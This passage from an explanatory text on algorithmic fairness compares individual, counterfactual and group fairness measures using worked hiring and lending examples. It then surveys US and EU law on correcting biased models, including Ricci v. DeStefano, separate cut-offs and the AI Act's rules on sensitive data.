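Binns adds that individual fairness is a group measure with very small groups, because everyone with the same recorded features still gets the same result. It therefore can't satisfy someone who objects to generalisation itself, as some do in the earlier debate about treating people as individuals.

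*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) describes individual and group fairness as potentially complementary, but *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* treats them as competing aims. The review also reports that companies use individual measures much less than group measures.

Binns's argument works well for the bank, because the clerks' leniency distorted the records without making women less reliable, but it works less well when the adjustment is an average. Suppose half of group B went to neglected schools, which lowered their scores by 0.27, and the other half went to good ones. Adding the average loss, 0.135, to every score in B gives the people from neglected schools half of what they lost and gives the others a bonus for a disadvantage they never had. An applicant from A who went to a neglected school gets nothing. Adjusting for the school would treat all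 these people more consistently, but it wouldn't fully equalise the groups if some of A went to neglected schools too. Individual and group fairness can therefore still conflict after the measure is adjusted.

### Whether consistency is enough

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly cannot be the definition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, but capable applicants could still complain that it treated them unfairly. The same is true if the makers of a criminal risk tool add the same large amount to everyone's score for no reason.

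Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that measures of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any violation of individual fairness should be provable with a finite amount of evidence. Individual fairness therefore does not rule out a college rejecting everyone, because no applicant is treated differently from another. But relying on comparisons can help an applicant, because one pair of similar people with very different chances is enough to prove a violation, whereas establishing a gap in selection rates takes many decisions.

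A more serious objection is that the distance already contains a judgement about what is fair. Fleisher compares two colleges. One uses a model that has learned from past decisions to favour white applicants, and the model predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. For each college, there is a distance under which it passes. Choosing between these distances requires a prior view about which uses of race are fair. The condition can therefore show that a college has applied its view consistently, but not that the view is right.

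Some researchers have tried to learn the distance by asking people which pairs of individuals are similar. Averaging many answers reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove prejudices that most respondents share. Fleisher recommends checking such a distance against group measures, which may reveal a pattern that nobody noticed in the individual comparisons.

Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always represent how alike two people are. For example, a college committee might be unable to decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that the two are equally far from the ideal applicant, Claire's distance must equal Bridget's both before and after the retest. But Claire has moved closer while Bridget has stayed where she was,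 and no set of numbers can satisfy all these requirements. The objection has less force in the worked example, where only one predicted outcome matters. However, that employer faced the same difficulty earlier, when it decided which aspects of the job would count as good performance.

Fleisher doesn't want to abandon individual fairness, and would use it alongside group measures as one test among several.

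### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid having to compare different people by comparing each person with an imagined version of herself. A prediction is counterfactually fair if she would have been equally likely to get it as a member of another group. In symbols, with Z for the group and X for the recorded features,

P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | X = x, Z = z),

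where Ŷ(z) is the prediction for her as a member of her own group, z, and Ŷ(z′) is the prediction she would have received in group z′.

A researcher calculates this by using a causal model to estimate the background traits that explain her record, changing her group in the model, and working out what her record and prediction would have been.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the effects are linear, adding race to the model makes the prices fair, because the model then subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving a measure of aggressiveness.

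Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex, 0.894 for one that did not, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The loss of accuracy was modest, but the counterfactually fair models are fair only if their assumptions about causes are right, and the researchers concede that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable".

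For example, suppose half of each group passes a test. Each person might have got the same result as a member of the other group, or each might have got the opposite result. Both possibilities fit the data, and no experiment can show which is true, because nobody can take the test as a member of both groups. The selection rates are equal either way, but selecting the people who passed is counterfactually fair in the first case and counterfactually unfair to everyone in the second.

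Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the criterion amounts to little more than equal selection rates. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that equal rates don't imply counterfactual fairness, for the reason just given. Silva, who helped devise the criterion, accepts that its simplest version implies equal rates under certain causal assumptions.

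*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same for a well-known case of university admissions, assuming that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. As with the pooled hiring figures earlier, women can have a lower overall admission rate simply because more of them apply to selective departments. This makes the result awkward, because the simplest version of counterfactual fairness would count the lower rate as unfair on the grounds that sex influenced which departments people chose. Other versions let the user specify which effects of sex are acceptable, but specifying them requires the kind of moral judgement that Fleisher describes.

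Counterfactual fairness, which compares each person with herself in the other group, can also require equal selection rates, reversing the usual conflict between individual and group fairness. Suppose that group membership caused the difference in scores in the worked example, and that everyone would have held the same rank in the other group. If finer scores let the employer rank the people who now tie, selecting the top 40% of each group would be counterfactually fair. But this replaces 60 people from A with 60 lower-scoring people from B, which broke the condition of Dwork and colleagues, so the two definitions of individual fairness disagree in this case.

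### What better measurement cannot settle

Suppose the employer knew exactly who would perform well. There are 536 such applicants for 400 jobs, so if it treated them all alike, each would have a chance of 400 ÷ 536, or about 75%. It would then select 44% of group A and 34% of group B. It could instead select 40% of each group without hiring any poor performers, but then a good worker from A would have a 68% chance of a job (240 of 354) and an equally good worker from B an 88% chance (160 of 182). Equal selection rates therefore conflict with treating equally good workers alike, even when the employer's records are perfect and everyone it hires would perform well.

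The employer could remove the conflict on paper by measuring something other than present ability, such as how well people would have performed if they had all gone to good schools. People who think the employer should do this disagree with its purpose rather than its data.

Changing the measure does not change what happens after the decision, either. Critics of counterfactual fairness have imagined a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study, and feared that the criterion would treat this applicant as merely average. Silva answers that if the disability never improves anyone's grades, a sensible counterfactually fair model will rank the applicant at least as high as someone without the disability who has the same grades. Silva takes more seriously the objection that the student may go on to struggle at law school for the same reason. Similarly, a business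 owner who faces prejudice from local customers is more likely to default on a loan, however the bank measures creditworthiness.

If a bank lends to this owner on equal terms, she may end up in debt, but refusing her adds to the harm the prejudice does her. Silva suggests sharing the risk, for example by using public or charitable funds to cover part of the loss if the business fails, or by letting struggling students transfer quickly to a course that suits them better.

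## Correcting a model without creating a new discrimination claim

An employer that narrows the gap in selection rates by selecting more people from group B may be sued by applicants from group A. Disparate impact law gives the employer a reason to narrow the gap, but disparate treatment law protects group A too, and some corrections deny its members jobs because of their group. The risk depends largely on how the employer uses group membership. It can use this information to find errors in its data, compare finished models, train a model, or set a different cut-off for each group.

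### The New Haven exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid consultants $100,000 to design and run them. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city could consider only the ten highest scorers for the eight lieutenant vacancies, and all ten were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody.

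White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exam then sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them five to four under Title VII. The majority held that the city had acted because of race, however good its intentions. An employer may take such race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable.

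This standard was a compromise. Requiring employers to be certain of a violation before acting would deter most of them from correcting anything, while accepting an honest fear of a lawsuit might lead them to discard good tests at the first sign of a disparity. New Haven's pass rates easily failed the four-fifths rule, but that satisfies only the first step of a disparate impact case. The majority found that the exams were job-related and saw no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. The four dissenters thought the exams were seriously flawed and that nobody had a vested right to promotion.

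The majority wrote that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultants had deliberately included a disproportionate number of minority firefighters in their job analyses, and had put two minority members on every three-person interview panel. The majority described both measures without criticism.

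### Correcting labels and data

The safest repair is to correct the records. In the earlier variation on the worked example, supervisors recorded a fifth of group B's good performers as poor. The employer needs to know each worker's group to discover this. It can then replace the ratings with a more reliable measure, such as output, and train a new model that applies one rule to everyone.

Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which supervisors mark down Black employees who are as productive as their colleagues. Removing those evaluations from the data may lower a white employee's chance of promotion, but Kim answers that nobody is entitled to a model that gives them an unfair advantage. Kim takes the same view of collecting more data about an under-represented group and of changing what the model predicts. The researchers made the second kind of change when they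 added health to the hospital algorithm, which had predicted only costs.

Unfortunately, the safest repair may achieve little. Suppose the employer has only the three original scores to work with and retrains on the correct labels without using group membership. The model can learn only the average for everyone with the same score:

| Original score | Really perform well: A | Really perform well: B | New score for everyone |
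|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 240 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 90 of 180 | 87.5 of 140 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 24 of 120 | 40 of 160 | 0.23 |

The scores rise, but the ranking stays the same, so the same 400 people get the jobs. With more detailed inputs, the new labels could change the weight of each input, and therefore the ranking. To use everything it has learned about the supervisors' mistakes, the employer would have to raise only group B's scores. That would give different scores to people with identical records because of their group, which is much harder to defend.

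### Choosing a model for its effect on the gap

In the earlier search for a less discriminatory model, the employer found a second model that selected 270 people from group A and 130 from group B, with as many good performers as the first. Suppose the employer adopts this model because the gap is smaller. In the simplest case, 30 people from A miss out on jobs they would have got under the first model. Whether they have a claim depends on whether the employer's reason for choosing the model counts as racial treatment.

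Kim thinks an employer that replaces a model to reduce a racial disparity usually does not discriminate against the group that did better under the first model. Kim argues that a prediction problem has no single correct model, so nobody in that group was entitled to the first model's results. The second model also applies the same rule to every applicant. The employer considered race when it chose the rule, but Kim thinks this is too remote from any one rejection to be its legal cause.

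Kim also points to court decisions about ordinary hiring and promotion. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a man lost a job to a woman after the employer had advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The court held that having to compete with more qualified people is not a legal injury. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white candidate lost his chance of promotion after the city replaced its promotion exam, partly because it hoped for more racially balanced results. The court distinguished this from *Ricci* because Buffalo had adopted a new test, whereas New Haven had thrown out the results of its test.

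Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, predicted that courts would treat methods that use race to correct a model as "algorithmic affirmative action", which needs special justification. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, saw no clear answer for an employer that uses race to counteract a model's disparate impact. Kim objects that a court should first decide whether the employer discriminated at all, and ask for a justification only if it did. The order matters because a developer who expects to have to justify every comparison between racial groups may decide not to make any.

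In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) imagine an employer who finds that a screening model favours white applicants, and who then retrains it on reweighted data or adopts a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that a court could treat either step as racial discrimination. A colour-blind reading of the Constitution threatens the repair more than the original problem, because a person who tries to reduce a disparity considers race, whereas a model can produce one, or rely on proxies for race, without anyone considering race.

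Banks and colleagues base this fear on the direction of the Supreme Court's recent decisions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious university admissions. In *Callais*, the 2026 case about congressional districts, it narrowed a statute that had required officials to consider racial effects. Five weeks later, an unsigned order referred to "our colorblind Constitution". Justice Scalia had argued in his *Ricci* concurrence that an employer who designs hiring practices to reach the same result as a quota is surely discriminating, and the Office of Legal Counsel has built on that related argument. Banks and colleagues do not endorse this reading of the Constitution, but they think the Court may adopt it.

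Kim has the better account of Title VII as it stands, since the *Ricci* majority expressly allowed employers to consider race when designing a test. But Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Callais*, and *Duffy* and *Maraschiello* do not bind the Supreme Court. Still, *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned universities that considered each applicant's race, and *Callais* concerned districts drawn along racial lines. Neither settled whether someone may choose a neutral rule partly for its racial effects. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a case that raised this question, in which parents challenged a Virginia school's admissions policy. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial make-up.

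The employer in the worked example has a second defence, at least for the second model. Comparing the first two models gives the employer strong evidence that it could lose at the third step of a Title VII case if it kept the first. New Haven lacked this kind of evidence. The defence is weaker for the third model in the search, which was slightly less accurate.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests limiting *Ricci* either to changes made after a test is in use or to changes that upset the expectations of people who have already taken it. The second limit suits software better, because companies often revise a model while they are using it. Under that limit, an employer could change its model after an audit, as long as it applied the new version only to future applicants. Rescoring people who had already applied would look more like what New Haven did, although few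 of them will have spent months preparing, as many of New Haven's test-takers had. Barocas and Selbst were more pessimistic, and warned that correcting a model after an audit might itself violate *Ricci*.

The system Meta built under its 2022 settlement goes further than most of these proposals because it rebalances the audience for a housing advertisement while it runs. It shows that a company can correct results on a large scale, but someone who is not shown an advertisement is less likely to sue than someone who is denied a promotion.

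### Using group membership only in training

Some developers try to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims by penalising the gap in selection rates during training, as in the search methods described earlier. The training process uses group membership, but the finished model does not. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines how such models affect individual applicants.

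In an invented example, an employer has always hired on work experience alone. Men have 11 years of it on average and women have five, so the employer hires far more men. Women also tend to have longer hair. When researchers trained a model to equalise hiring rates, it nearly succeeded, but by favouring people with long hair. It rejected some women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected some less experienced men with long hair in their place.

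This happens because the model must select more women without using sex as an input. It therefore gives weight to anything that distinguishes women from men, whether or not it has to do with the work. Lipton and colleagues point out that this also gives developers a reason to add inputs that reveal a person's sex and are otherwise useless.

They found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained an ordinary model and one with a penalty for the gap in admission rates between men and women. The second model rejected 43 people in the test data whom the first would have admitted. Five of the 43 were women, and all five had records that otherwise resembled men's.

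*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women may therefore leave a woman who enters machine learning worse off. If applicants notice this, the correction could discourage women from entering the fields with the fewest women.

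The legal position is uncertain. The employer uses group membership only at the design stage, which fits the majority's remarks in *Ricci*, and two applicants with the same inputs get the same result. But if the inputs reveal everyone's group, a flexible enough model can do what separate cut-offs would do. Lipton and colleagues think it should then be no less suspect than a model that uses the group directly. A rejected applicant could also apply the test from the earlier postcode example and argue that hair length influences the decision only because of its link with sex, since it does not predict performance among women or among men.

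### Separate cut-offs

The most direct repair is to accept lower scores from group B. To satisfy the four-fifths rule while still filling 400 jobs, the employer in the worked example must move 40 places:

| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected from group A | 300 of 600 (50%) | 260 of 600 (43.3%) |
| Selected from group B | 100 of 400 (25%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.50 | 0.81 |
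| Would perform well | 320 | 308 |

All 260 people from group A score 0.8. From group B, the employer takes the 100 who score 0.8 and 40 of the 140 who score 0.5, so the number of good performers is

260 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 308.

The employer loses only 12 good performers, but 40 people from group A lose jobs to 40 people with lower scores. Each of those 40 people from group A could bring a disparate treatment claim and would have little need for an expert, because the employer's own rule depends on group membership. The repair may not end the dispute with group B either, since the remaining gap is statistically significant.

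Lipton and colleagues nevertheless prefer separate cut-offs for each group to hiding the attribute. They prove that, for a given set of inputs, separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to bring selection rates within a chosen distance of each other. Once the employer has decided how many people to select from each group, the most accurate choice is to take the highest scorers in each. Nobody then loses a place to a lower scorer from their own group, and the employer can ensure that nobody in group B is worse off than before. People can also see the policy and argue about it.

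In the admissions data, the ordinary model selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%, while separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy and almost 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On five public data sets, separate cut-offs came at least as close to equal rates as the training-only method did at the same accuracy. However, the proof assumes that the inputs stay the same. The third model in the earlier search had a ratio of 0.90 and selected 312 good performers. It beat the separate cut-offs on both measures, so an employer that can find such a model does not need them.

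American employers generally can't use this repair. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported job-seekers' test results as percentiles within their own racial group. A score used to decide who gets a job looks very much like a test score, though a company might argue that a classifier is not a test.

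The ban also covers subtler adjustments. New Haven argued that it could have given the oral exam more weight, or rounded the scores so that more candidates tied. Rounding would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for promotion. The Supreme Court answered that if the city had seen the results and then changed the weights to help minority candidates, it could have broken the ban, and that rounding the scores in the same way would have broken it. An employer that changes the weights in its model after seeing who would be selected runs a similar risk.

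Physical tests are a partial exception. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the two standards demanded the same level of fitness. An employer might try to defend other separate cut-offs for men and women with the same argument, but the court relied on physical differences between the sexes, which have little to do with most office jobs.

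*Students for Fair Admissions* rules out many of the remaining ways to correct a model outside employment. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had counted race in favour of some applicants as one factor among many, and the Court held that both programmes were unlawful. A public university that added points to group B's scores would do the same thing more mechanically. The decision binds governments through the Constitution and, through Title VI, private universities that receive federal money.

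An employer could also try to defend separate treatment as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed Kaiser Aluminum to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held under 2% of the skilled jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local workforce. The Court stressed that the programme was temporary, did not cause any white worker to lose a job and left half the places open to white workers. The 1991 Act did not change whether valid affirmative action plans are lawful, so an employer could argue that such a plan may still include separate cut-offs. But *Weber* concerned training places, not test scores, and a court might decide that a plan is not valid if it breaks the specific ban on adjusting scores.

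Ho and Xiang looked for a solution in government contracting law, which, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences. But there too the Supreme Court has required a strong basis in evidence that a racial preference is needed to remedy past discrimination. A city could justify a preference this way only if it had investigated and documented the discrimination.

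### Making one group worse off

A selection-rate ratio can rise without anyone in the lower group gaining. Lipton and colleagues tried the training-only method on data used to predict which customers would leave a company. The model selected 15% of one group and 30% of the other before the correction, and 16% and 19% after it. The ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.84, almost entirely because the higher rate fell. The same thing could happen with loans, where the stakes are higher.

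Suppose the 1,000 people in the worked example want loans, and the scores are their chances of repaying. The lender currently approves everyone who scores 0.8. Unlike the employer, it has no fixed number of places to fill, so it can reach a ratio of 0.8 in two ways:

- approve 60 more people from group B, all with a score of 0.5
- refuse 113 people from group A whom it now approves

If each default wipes out the profit on three good loans, the first option costs the lender the profit on 60 good loans and the second only about 23. A lender that cares only about the ratio and its profits will therefore refuse the 113, even though about 90 of them would have repaid and refusing them doesn't get anyone in group B a loan.

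Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake. One reply, that people have no right to keep an advantage that came from biased records, works where the lender has overestimated group A but not where its estimates are accurate, as they are here. A regulator could discourage levelling down by checking how each group's approval rate changed as well as the ratio between the two rates. New Haven's decision was open to the same objection, since throwing out the exams denied the successful candidates their promotions without promoting anyone else.

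### Positive action and sensitive data in Europe

European law allows "positive action", measures that favour a disadvantaged group, within limits set mainly by cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

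The separate cut-offs in the worked example would probably fail under these cases, because they put people who score 0.5 ahead of people who score 0.8. If the employer had only 350 jobs, it could fill them all from the 400 applicants tied at 0.8. It might then be able to favour group B among those applicants if it also considered each person's circumstances.

Such ties have to be genuine. British law lets employers favour an under-represented group when candidates are equally qualified, and Cheshire police relied on this when they treated 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally good. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of a rejected candidate, a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not equal. An employer that gives 1,000 people only three different scores could face the same criticism.

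All these repairs require knowing who belongs to which group, at least while testing the model. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so a company can check for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring and credit-scoring models, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, will not do. They must also protect the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An amendment in 2026 extended this permission beyond the providers of high-risk systems. The permission does not change what counts as discrimination, so a company that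 lawfully uses ethnicity to find a gap still needs a lawful way to close it. It also does not oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, and many will prefer not to tell a company that is deciding whether to hire them.
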